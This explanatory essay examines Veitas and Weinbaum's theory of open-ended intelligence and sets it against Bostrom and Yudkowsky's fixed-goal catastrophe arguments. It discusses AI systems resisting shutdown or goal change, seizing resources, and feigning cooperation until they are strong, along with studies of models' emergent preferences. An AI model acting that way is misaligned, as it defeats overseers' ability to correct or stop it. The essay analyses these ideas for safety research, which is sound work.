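# Viktoras Veitas's critique of goal-based AGI safety and the case for open-endedness

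## Who Viktoras Veitas is and the view of AGI he rejects

Viktoras Veitas, who also goes by Kabir Veitas, is an AI researcher and a co-founder of NuNet, a company that builds software for sharing computing power. His academic work is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can. AGI researchers commonly treat intelligence as skill at reaching goals. Veitas, writing mostly with the engineer and philosopher David Weinbaum (known as Weaver), regards this skill as a special case of intelligence. They describe intelligence as a process in which agents and their goals take shape together, and call this process open-ended intelligence.

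The dispute matters for AI safety because the best-known argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity assumes a machine with a fixed goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed that argument from the early 2000s on.

Veitas came to the subject from business. His NuNet biography lists a degree in business administration (1997), master's degrees in international business management (2007) and AI (2009), and jobs in strategic consulting and executive roles. He joined the Centre Leo Apostel, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, in February 2012, according to researchportal.be's *Viktoras Veitas*. He and Weinbaum worked at the same university's Global Brain Institute, named after the metaphor of people, computers and the links between them as society's nervous system. Veitas completed his doctorate in 2019 under Francis Heylighen, who has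 written about that idea for decades.

The foundation behind SingularityNET, a decentralized AI network led by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, partly funded the thesis. Veitas also worked at SingularityNET as an AI researcher and co-founded its spinoff, NuNet, with Weinbaum and Goertzel. NuNet dates the spinoff to 2018, while Veitas says in The Cryptonomist's *Interview with Nunet, a global economy of decentralized computing* that incubation began in 2019.

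Goertzel sat on the committee that examined the thesis, co-edited the book that carried one of the joint papers, and wrote the review that contrasts Veitas and Weinbaum with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. His support for Veitas and Weinbaum's view is worth having, but it carries less weight than an outsider's would because he is a colleague.

### The texts and who wrote them

Most of Veitas's position appears in three works. The earliest, *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014), has a note on its first page crediting both authors equally. It describes a future society of many different intelligences, human and artificial, and treats the technological Singularity (the moment when machines overtake human intelligence) as a long process of "intelligence expansion" that began with the first tools. Neither author claims to know whether a Singularity will happen.

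A year later, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), this time with Weinbaum's name first, set out the philosophical core in *Open Ended Intelligence The individuation of Intelligent Agents*. Veitas (2019) applies that philosophy to computing in his thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems*, with a model of decentralized software and a simulation of it. The thesis is the only long text he wrote alone.

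The thesis chapter on open-ended intelligence draws on three joint papers: the 2015 paper, a companion piece on cognitive development, and a further text by Veitas and Weinbaum (2017), in *Living Cognitive Society*. Veitas refers readers to Weinbaum's 2018 dissertation for the full metaphysics. He writes "we" by default, because he thinks ideas never have a single source, and keeps "I" for his own intuitions, which helps with attribution.

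Veitas does not seem to have written anything as sole author that is mainly about AI safety. In the Cryptonomist interview, he worries about ownership, specifically a handful of large companies controlling AI and cloud computing. He comes closest to the subject of safety in a first-person passage early in the thesis, where he discusses why the idea that AI will take over the world and exterminate humans "resonates so well" in some, mostly Western, societies. Citing Bostrom, he says part of the reason is that people keep reducing intelligence to efficient optimization, at which machines are likely to beat them. He adds that these societies already measure people by how well they perform as soldiers, spouses or employees. His own view is that "intelligence is much more than optimization."

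Veitas offers an explanation of why the fear persuades people, but he does not yet argue that it is mistaken, and he never addresses Bostrom's reasoning step by step in the thesis. He returns to the theme in the closing pages only to contrast two futures, one in which societies build their machines as instruments of destruction and one in which they build them as "open-ended companions in evolution".

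Anyone who wants Veitas's position on AI safety therefore has to assemble it from these works. The safety conclusion appears most openly in Goertzel's (2015) review of *Superintelligence*. Goertzel argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky mistake the dangers of building AI to maximize rewards for dangers of AI in general. If intelligence is open-ended in Weinbaum and Veitas's sense, he thinks, the dangers no longer "loom so large". Goertzel drew this inference himself, using Weinbaum and Veitas's account of intelligence as his premise.

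### Intelligence as success at goals

The account of intelligence that all three push against has a standard form. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and looked for what they had in common. They settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned the phrase into a formula:

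Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols stand for the following:

- π is the agent, understood as a rule. It takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is one environment. It answers each action with a new observation and a reward, which is simply a number.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with rewards scaled so that they never add up to more than 1.
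- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, averaged over the different ways their interaction might go.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it.
- Σ adds up the results, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment whose shortest program takes 10 bits adds at most 1/1,024 of a point to the score, and one that takes 20 bits adds at most about a millionth. Suppose only two environments existed, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one scores about 0.119. An agent that expects 0.5 in the simple one and a perfect 1.0 in the complex one scores about 0.094, so it ranks lower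 even though it does better in the complex environment. The full set contains infinitely many environments, and a high score requires an agent to do well in a great many of them, above all the simple ones.

Hutter had already described an ideal agent, AIXI, that attains the highest possible score. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It drops the hypotheses that its observations contradict, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, since no program can work out the length of the shortest program for every environment. Veitas acknowledges that scaled-down agents built on the same principles have learned several rather simple environments without any adjustment between them.

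Goertzel once defined intelligence similarly, as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, but added the condition that the system use its computing resources efficiently. Veitas traces this view back to William James, who in 1890 took the pursuit of future ends as the mark of a mind. Veitas calls this family of views goal-oriented intelligence and gives it three features: a fairly sharp boundary between the agent and an environment it can come to know, goals that exist before the agent acts, and behaviour driven by rewards for meeting those goals. He and Weinbaum object to all three as part of the conceptual argument.

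Writers on safety usually speak of utility where Legg and Hutter speak of reward. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. For each possible action, a utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total. It would choose an even chance of 30 or 0 over a certain 10, because the gamble is worth 15 on average. Economists base their case for this model on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Under the theorem, if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

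The theorem puts no limit on what the function favours. It could count happy people or grains of sand.

An agent built to maximize a reward signal might do best by seizing control of the signal, while an agent with a utility function over the state of the world would gain nothing by deceiving itself about that state. In both models, though, the standard of success is fixed before the agent acts, and nothing it learns gives it a reason to revise that standard.

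### From a fixed goal to a catastrophe

Bostrom set out the two central claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which Veitas cites. By "intelligence" he means roughly what Legg and Hutter mean, skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allows that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. In the argument, it counters the reassuring idea that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to want something decent.

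Orthogonality alone would say little about how such a machine would behave. Bostrom narrows the possibilities with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. He lists self-preservation, since an agent that no longer exists can seldom advance its goal, along with gathering resources, developing better technology and improving the agent's own thinking. Most relevant to the disagreement with Veitas is what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent has to judge any change to its final goal by the goal it has now, and by that measure the change nearly always looks like a loss. So a capable agent would tend to protect its goal from revision, whether by its makers or by itself.

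On this view, the first goal has to be the right one, and Yudkowsky argued that getting it right is hard. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claimed that a future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing that people would find worthwhile. He held that human values have many parts, and that getting most of them right does not secure most of what makes a future worthwhile, just as dialling nine digits of a ten-digit telephone number does not reach the person. His main example is boredom. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

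The paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom used in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, combines orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Someone builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. By orthogonality, its intelligence doesn't lead it to find the goal silly. By instrumental convergence, it has reason to acquire matter and energy and to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its goal. It turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories, and people die because they are in the way and consist of usable atoms. The machine needs no malice to do this, and the story doesn't depend on paperclips, which Bostrom chose because they are trivial.

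Goertzel finds nearly all the main ideas of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in Yudkowsky's earlier or contemporary writing, usually put more bluntly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have since diverged in emphasis. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would give life meaning if superintelligence arrived and went well. In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that people alive today could have reason to accept a considerable chance of catastrophe. He still treats misaligned superintelligence as a real danger, but now weighs it against the deaths that delay would allow.

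Yudkowsky's position has hardened, and in 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book's argument depends much less on someone writing down the AI's goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and that the resulting preferences need not match what the engineers were scoring. They compare this to natural selection, which "trained" humans to reproduce, yet humans ended up with contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. They expect a superintelligence with such accidental preferences to gather resources and resist correction just as the paperclip machine would, and they call for an international halt to the work that could produce one.

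## The conceptual argument that intelligence forms its own goals

The argument that a fixed goal leads to catastrophe starts with a machine that already has its goal. Weinbaum and Veitas ask how anything comes to have a goal. In their 2015 paper, they first criticize the standard definition of intelligence as success at achieving goals, which Legg and Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They then propose a replacement, which is less convincing than their criticism.

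### What the standard definition takes for granted

Weinbaum and Veitas find four presumptions in the definition. One is a sharp boundary between agent and environment. Drawing this boundary also settles what kinds of observation and action can cross it. But such boundaries form over time. An embryo or an ant colony has to separate itself from its surroundings before it can act on them, and this process may involve a kind of intelligence that the definition leaves out.

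The definition also assumes that the environment exists in advance, so that learning only reduces the agent's ignorance of it. They object that real agents and environments reshape each other, most obviously when the environment contains other agents whose aims form during the encounter. This objection is partly overstated. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment's next response can depend on everything the agent has done so far, and only the rule behind the responses stays fixed. A program whose goals shift as it interacts is still a program, so the framework already includes environments that contain one. The objection does hold when the environment contains an equal of Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, so a world with a second AIXI in it falls outside the computable environments that the definition considers.

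Weinbaum and Veitas also point out that environments do not really give rewards. Some states of the world are better than others for an agent, given what it wants, so a reward presupposes a goal. Setting a goal means stating a problem, and they hold that general intelligence starts earlier, with forming or noticing problems. Legg and Hutter had considered part of this. They decided against building the goal into the agent, because that would limit each agent to one goal. Instead, they used reward to inform the agent of its goal, so it can discover the goal but does not help form it. They also allowed that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but thought this intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence".

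The remaining presumption is that the agent starts out able to match actions to observations and evaluate rewards, although every known intelligent creature got its abilities through evolution and growth.

### A goal that covers everything

Weinbaum and Veitas reject a universal goal as a way around the problem that any particular goal makes intelligence partial. Such a goal would cover all the others, much as AIXI's starting assumptions cover all computable environments. They call this absurd because whatever the agent does for some of the goals will work against others.

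Suppose an agent has two possible actions, A and B, and two opposite goals. One goal rewards A with 1 and B with 0, and the other does the reverse. If the agent weights the goals equally, it expects 0.5 from each action, so the combined goal gives it no reason to choose one over the other. Adopting a particular goal breaks the tie and gives the agent what Weinbaum and Veitas call a perspective on its surroundings. They conclude that a perspective has to form, perhaps gradually, before problem-solving can start, and that forming one also takes intelligence.

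The tie breaks if the agent chooses ten times under the same goal and sees its reward after each choice. It can try A, stay with A if A is rewarded, and otherwise switch to B. Its expected reward is 0.5 for the first choice and 1 for each of the other nine, or 9.5 in total, while an agent that always picks A averages 5. Weinbaum and Veitas could fairly answer that this agent no longer serves a universal goal, since it has learned from the rewards which particular goal applies. But it started without knowing its goal and still behaved intelligently.

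Legg and Hutter's measure weights goals unequally, because simpler environments count for more. If the shortest program for the environment that rewards A is two bits shorter than the shortest program for the one that rewards B, the environment that rewards A gets four times the weight, so A scores higher.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Theorists set the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealized computer that runs the programs, and a different choice could make the environment that rewards B the simpler one. For many purposes the choice hardly matters, because switching machines changes each length by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that it does matter for AIXI.

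One of their constructions restores the tie. It uses an agent with a limited lifetime and two possible actions, and a reference machine that treats the start of every program as a key, with one binary digit for each step of the agent's life. Where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before the environment receives it. All keys have equal weight. With a lifetime of one step, this turns an environment with rewards (1, 0) into an equal mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the example above. With a longer lifetime, each step has its own independent swap, so trying A first no longer helps, and every way of behaving is equally good.

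Another construction makes the agent dogmatic. For any computable way of behaving, Leike and Hutter can supply a machine that gives heavy weight to a world where any departure from that behaviour brings zero reward forever. AIXI then sticks to the behaviour as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from it, so it never finds out that the penalty isn't real. The same method can give an agent that does nothing a score very close to the maximum. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Hutter himself co-proposed, is "entirely subjective".

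They do call these machines unnatural, and the machine that produces the tie stops working if the agent's lifetime grows. But they know of no criterion that picks out the natural machines. One serious attempt to find one failed, and requiring that machines be easy to translate into each other only moves the arbitrary choice elsewhere. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) separately objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those at or below 100 bits.

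The universal-goal argument does not show that general-purpose goal-seeking is absurd, but it does support a weaker conclusion. The mathematics leaves the weighting open, and choosing a weighting amounts to adopting a perspective. However, the weighting could come from a programmer or natural selection, and the argument does not show that it has to come from the agent's own intelligence.

### How goals form

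Weinbaum and Veitas ask what it means to become intelligent rather than what it means to be intelligent. Their answer draws on the French philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Gilles Deleuze, and Veitas credits Weinbaum with introducing him to this way of thinking. Simondon objected that philosophers since Aristotle had started with finished individuals and explained new ones by pointing to older ones. He started instead with individuation, the process by which something becomes a distinct individual, and treated any individual as a temporary stage in that process.

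Their example is two people arguing about something they have to do together. Each wants to persuade the other, and that tension keeps the argument going. One may suddenly see the other's point, or the argument may turn violent. If they settle part of it, they come away with a shared position and some remaining disagreements, which may start another argument. On this view, they could not have predicted the outcome from any rule that existed beforehand. Simondon's own example is a crystal growing in a solution, where each layer serves as a template for the next.

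Weinbaum and Veitas use the term "sense-making" for the process by which a mind forms. In this process, objects, the relations between them and a self distinct from them all emerge from a situation that had none of these. The idea comes from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that treats cognition as something organisms do by acting on their surroundings. Enactivists such as Ezequiel Di Paolo hold that only a system that already maintains itself can make sense of anything, but Weinbaum and Veitas think sense-making starts before there is anyone for whom things could make sense.

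Their model of coordination starts with a large population of varied units that can affect each other. By chance, some affect each other more than they affect the rest, which creates a faint boundary around them. If these frequent interactions become more frequent still, the boundary sharpens. Similarly, in a crowd of people who speak different languages, people drift toward those they understand and form groups that nobody planned. Units also adjust their behaviour to each other's, and some groups begin to sustain themselves and act as single units in a larger population, where the process repeats. Open-ended intelligence is this growth of coordination among units that begin with little or nothing in common.

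Values come out of the same process. On the standard account, a value measures how well things are going relative to a goal, so the goal must come first. Enactivists say organisms generate their own values, but keep one supreme value, the organism's continued existence. Weinbaum and Veitas do without this supreme value too. They compare the way values form to the way a price forms in a large market, where stalls charge different prices for the same goods until news spreads and the differences shrink. Before values settle, there are only "proto-values", which may conflict. Once something holds a value steady, as a body holds its temperature, the value helps define what that thing is, and ordinary goal-seeking can take over.

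The market example supports a weaker claim than Weinbaum and Veitas need. Buyers and sellers already want to pay less or earn more, so the example shows new values forming out of older ones. Weinbaum and Veitas would say that those wants themselves formed at a lower level, among units that had no values. The market example doesn't show this, though it may well be true, since creatures that want things evolved from matter that had no wants.

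### A child's first two years

A growing child is a better example. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2014) use psychologist Jean Piaget's six stages of infancy. A newborn starts with reflexes, learns to coordinate and repeat them, and then learns to repeat actions that made something interesting happen. It starts using means to reach an end and searching for objects that are out of sight only in the fourth stage. It then experiments with new means and finally can invent them in its imagination.

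Action can come before a goal. A baby who shakes a rattle by accident, hears the noise and shakes it again did not have the goal of making noise before the first shake. The boundary of the self also moves. On the psychologist Robert Kegan's account, what a child takes to be part of itself at one stage becomes part of its environment at the next. All four presumptions look wrong for a newborn, because its boundary, world of objects, goals and abilities are still forming.

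The 2014 paper also describes how a mind moves from one stage to the next. A mind has more possible next steps, and is less predictable, when its beliefs conflict than when they fit together. The authors suggest that emotions guide the choice by making the mind more or less sensitive to what happens around it. They doubt that development has to end, and think the familiar stages look fixed partly because children grow up under similar influences from parents, peers and genes.

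A defender of the goal-based view can accept nearly all of this and still point to hunger and pain as sources of inborn goals. The same paper cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who distinguishes emotions "wired from birth", which amount to drives and instincts, from those that people acquire by connecting the inborn ones with new objects and situations. If he is right, a baby's new goals may all derive from a few inborn ones. Legg and Hutter also allow for growth. They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and decide that what matters is how quickly an agent learns. But their definition does not cover changes in the standard for judging whether learning has succeeded. Piaget's stages are not enough to determine whether children's standards change in this way or children only find new ways to satisfy old drives.

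### Freedom and constraint

In his thesis, Veitas places theories of intelligence on a scale from complete freedom to complete constraint, according to how much room they leave for an agent to develop. He considers how far the agent and its environment can change each other, how far goals can shift, and how much efficiency matters. He puts open-ended intelligence at the free end. He intends the scale informally and admits that these considerations overlap, since something can be efficient only relative to a goal.

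The scale helps explain why he does not treat goal-seeking as an illusion. In his picture, development begins with few constraints and creates more as it goes, and each new constraint shapes what can come next. He calls this process progressive determination. A newborn's intelligence is only a potential until long care and interaction realize it, and he cites brain-imaging studies in which development continues up to age 25. An agent with definite goals is one possible product of this process. Similarly, he regards the search for a single best picture of the world as a special case of a process that more often branches out.

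The argument is limited because the origin of goal-directed agents, if they do arise, is a poor guide to how they behave afterwards. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves expect a system with settled values to resist change. But they think fully settled identities are uncommon, and that most things have "fluid identities", which keep most of their features from one moment to the next but can drift a long way over time. Whether advanced AI would have a fluid identity is an empirical question that is important for safety.

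### The agent inside its environment

Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues have also rejected the sharp line between agent and environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and she is made of the same material, so she can alter herself. No screen or controller marks where she stops and the world starts. AIXI resembles Alexei, but any real machine would be in Emmy's position.

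Reasoning about itself as part of the world causes trouble for an agent even in a choice between five dollars and ten. The agent searches for a proof that one option pays more, then takes that option. In formal logic, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent does not take the ten. A proof of that sentence would make the agent take the five, which would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself. Demski and Garrabrant use the theorem to show that an agent with enough time will find the circular proof and take the five.

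Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the Alexei picture is unrealistic for general-purpose AI and gets less reliable as systems become smarter. This is close to what Weinbaum and Veitas say about the boundary, and Demski and Garrabrant have no stake in their theory. But a theorist can evidently give up the sharp boundary and still think in terms of agents with goals, as Demski and Garrabrant do. One of Emmy's problems is how to improve herself without changing her original goals in undesirable ways, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas think forming new goals can be intelligence at work.

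Hutter has since partly answered the objection in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a reworking of AIXI that he co-wrote. The new agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and its hypotheses describe whole universes with the agent inside. These can include other agents as powerful as itself, which the original AIXI could not consider. The paper's main illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. Each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The new agent can reason that its copy will choose as it does, and so cooperate. This answers much of the complaint about agents that shape each other, but the agents still maximize a reward they had no part in forming.

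### Whether anyone could test or build it

Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that much is missing from their account. They write that open-ended intelligence "can never be spoken of clearly". In 2015 they had no simulation of it, were unsure whether anyone could measure individuation in general, and accepted that a process with unpredictable products would be hard to use.

They do sketch a measure of intelligence with two components, integration and operational complexity. Integration is the sum of the units' separate uncertainties, in bits, minus the uncertainty of the group as a whole. It is zero when the units are independent. Operational complexity is meant to capture how many different behaviours the group can show. Intelligence is an unspecified function of the two that should favour a balance between them, because independent units don't form a group and units that all do the same thing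 are redundant.

Weinbaum and Veitas's formula for operational complexity does not match that description. It adds up how much information one part of the group gives about the rest, averaged over the ways of dividing the group. Four fair coins that land independently have 16 possible patterns, and in the text Weinbaum and Veitas credit such a group with the highest operational complexity. The formula gives it zero, because knowing how one coin landed gives no information about the others. If the coins always match, there are only two patterns, yet the formula gives 2 bits, so it ranks the two groups the wrong way round. Weinbaum and Veitas call the formulas simplified and preliminary, and the error does not refute the theory, but nobody could test the theory with the measure as it stands.

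The concept's breadth is a more serious problem. On this view, galaxies, rivers and wars all show some limited intelligence. Weinbaum and Veitas also treat every individual as the solution to a problem that becomes apparent only from the solution. On those terms any outcome solves some problem, so it is hard to see what observation could count against the theory.

Goertzel is sympathetic but has some of the same reservations. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe a software framework for AGI intended both to be open-ended and to pursue explicit goals. In a passage of his own, Goertzel says that Weinbaum's account made him rethink his fixation on complex goals, but he calls the account "partly impressionistic" and not fully rigorous.

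In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, Goertzel offers a rough formalization in which an observer picks out a system and the chain of later systems that count as its continuations. The more complex the surroundings in which the chain continues, and the more complex its interactions with them, the more intelligent it is. This is clearer than Weinbaum and Veitas's 2015 version, but the result depends on the observer, much as Legg and Hutter's score depends on the reference machine. Goertzel also thinks that an observer can often identify an open-ended system's goals in hindsight, but generally cannot predict which goals it will have after it transforms itself. To be testable, the theory would have to rule something out in advance, for instance that systems with a certain design will keep their original goals. Weinbaum and Veitas's 2015 paper makes no such prediction.

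## Thought experiments and model studies on whether an AI's values can be fixed

If intelligence forms its own goals, two conclusions might follow for AI safety. One is that fixed values cannot last in a general intelligence, so any plan that depends on them will fail. The other is that imposing fixed values would be wrong or harmful, whether or not they last. These conclusions are in tension, since people who object to imposing values usually assume that it could work.

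### How far each author goes

In his thesis passage on AI takeover, Veitas commits to neither conclusion. He comes closest when he describes intelligence as creative exploration "via constant re-definition of itself", which suggests a mind that would not keep one goal forever. But he does not discuss there whether engineers could build a capable machine without this trait. His complaint that societies judge people by their performance is partly moral, but he doesn't extend it to machines.

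After presenting open-ended intelligence at a 2015 conference in Berlin, Weinbaum went further in reply to a question from Goertzel about Bostrom. He called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, a deeply flawed understanding of intelligence. He said competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". But in the same reply he accepted that people could force future agents to follow rigid goals. He compared this to slavery, said such stories have no happy end, and agreed that the path is very dangerous. He blamed a narrow approach to the science of intelligence rather than the technology itself.

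His reply therefore supports the objection to imposing values better than the claim that imposed values cannot last. If people can force a rigid goal on an intelligent agent, then the agent's competence does not always determine its goals, at least for a time.

The slavery comparison also needs more support than he gave it. An enslaved person already has aims that the owner overrides, whereas a machine that had its goal from the beginning has no earlier aims to override. Weinbaum could answer that a general intelligence would have formed other goals if left alone, but he would still have to show that it has interests that a fixed goal could harm. The comparison works better as a warning, because an agent has a reason to get around imposed goals that conflict with its own.

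Goertzel bases an argument about AGI safety on the idea of open-ended intelligence, and he agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky more than his conclusion suggests. He agrees that an AGI with human-friendly goals would probably lose them if it could modify itself freely. He partly agrees that its new goals would have little to do with human values. He mainly disputes the claim that this would probably kill everyone.

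Goertzel attributes all these beliefs to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but the one about losing goals is a poor match for Bostrom, who expects capable agents to protect their goals.

### Goertzel on the paperclip machine

In a 2012 debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, Goertzel discussed a variant of the paperclip maximizer that makes Mickey Mouses. He argued that a complex system is very unlikely to organize itself into a superhuman intelligence with such a stupid goal. He accepted that this might be possible in principle, but said that thermodynamics also allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. He argued that the AGIs people meet will have grown out of systems that people built and taught, so he saw little point in asking what a mind picked at random would want.

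This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis as a forecast. It doesn't refute the thesis, which claims only that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom's argument requires only that possibility. To reassure anyone, Goertzel has to show that teaching will give real machines good goals.

Bostrom gives examples of goals that go wrong. A machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If its makers rule out interfering with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Goertzel thinks these examples count only against simplistic designs. An AI that absorbed human values by dealing with people would have no short formula to misapply. But he concedes that it could still learn the wrong lessons, or cooperate while it was weak and turn on people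 once it was strong. This concession means that the danger is not limited to machines that maximize a reward.

Veitas's most direct argument against fixed goals is about competition. Suppose system A can build any successor, while system B builds only successors that keep its identity or its utility function. A has more designs to choose from, so it should win a struggle for power. If there are 100 possible designs, only 10 keep B's goal, and a design's power is unrelated to its goal, then there is a 90% chance that B can't build the most powerful one.

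The argument gives some support to the claim that fixed values cannot last, but only where rivals are closely matched. A system with no serious competitor could keep its goal. Goertzel doubts that a simple contest between powerful AGIs is likely. The winners he describes care only about creating the most powerful successors they can, which would not make them safe to live with.

### Why changing goals may be no safer

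A capable machine that pursued a harmful goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might do irreversible damage, such as human extinction, before it dropped that goal. If it had a one-in-ten chance each day of dropping the goal, it would keep it for ten days on average, which might be long enough to do such damage.

An agent that remakes its goals also has no evident reason to keep caring about people. If human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, every revision could remove an essential part of them. Suppose there are ten such parts, and each has a 99% chance of surviving a round of revision. The chance that all ten survive is about 90% after one round, but less than 1% after fifty.

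That calculation assumes that lost values never come back, but contact with people might restore them. Goertzel hopes for something similar. He wants developers to build "intrinsically cooperative" AGIs because he expects them to stay open to feedback. But cooperativeness would protect people only if it lasted while the AGIs' other goals changed. His plan relies on at least one lasting value, so he cannot also claim that no value can last.

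Instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to call for the same means, doesn't depend on where a goal came from. An agent that gradually developed a passion for mathematics would have as much use for computing power as one built to do mathematics. Goertzel objects that Bostrom's claim about a "wide range" of goals could mean 90% of them or 0.01%, and that nobody knows enough to say which. He also suspects that people are projecting their own instinct for self-preservation onto machines.

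Veitas has a point about self-preservation and protecting goals, since an agent might not mind being replaced or changed. But an agent with ambitious goals, even temporary ones, would probably still have a use for energy or computing power.

### Designs that leave the goal open

Many alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human values, no longer assume that someone will write down a complete goal in advance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are. The machines would learn about these preferences from what people do.

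Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) why such a machine might leave its off switch alone. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to its owner. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for the owner, who knows the action's value, the owner will allow the action when it is worth 10 and switch the robot off otherwise, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The advantage shrinks if the owner makes mistakes, and it disappears if the robot becomes certain of what the owner wants.

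OpenAI takes a less mathematical approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI still sets firm limits and keeps the models under human oversight. Within those limits, it wants models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, and it expects more capable models to need more judgment.

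Neither approach involves a rigid goal like making paperclips, so a critic who attacks only such goals misses much of current practice. But both keep something fixed. Russell's machine may revise its beliefs about what people want, but not its aim of satisfying those wants. Weinbaum's objection to "externally imposed value systems" would still apply to both, as would the doubt about whether any value can last.

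### What trained models seem to prefer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer a partial test of these ideas because nobody writes a utility function into them. If they have consistent preferences, those preferences formed during training.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model simply favoured whichever came first. They then checked whether a utility function could reproduce the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers:

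P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model is expected to choose the first about 84% of the time. The model's preferences are more coherent the closer its actual choices come to such predictions.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The models also had some preferences that no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

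Both sides can find support in these results. The models acquired values that nobody specified, which fits the view that goals form during development. Larger models also had preferences more similar to one another's, so in this limited sense competence and goals did go together, as Weinbaum said. Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping training data is the cause, which would be consistent with orthogonality, since similar training can produce similar goals even if orthogonality is true.

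Other results look more like Bostrom's picture. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. The larger the model, the more its answers disfavoured futures that reversed its strong preferences. The researchers stress that this does not show models actively resisting changes to their values. They changed a small model's values fairly easily by training it on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that developers can put values into a model, but not that the values would survive years of further learning.

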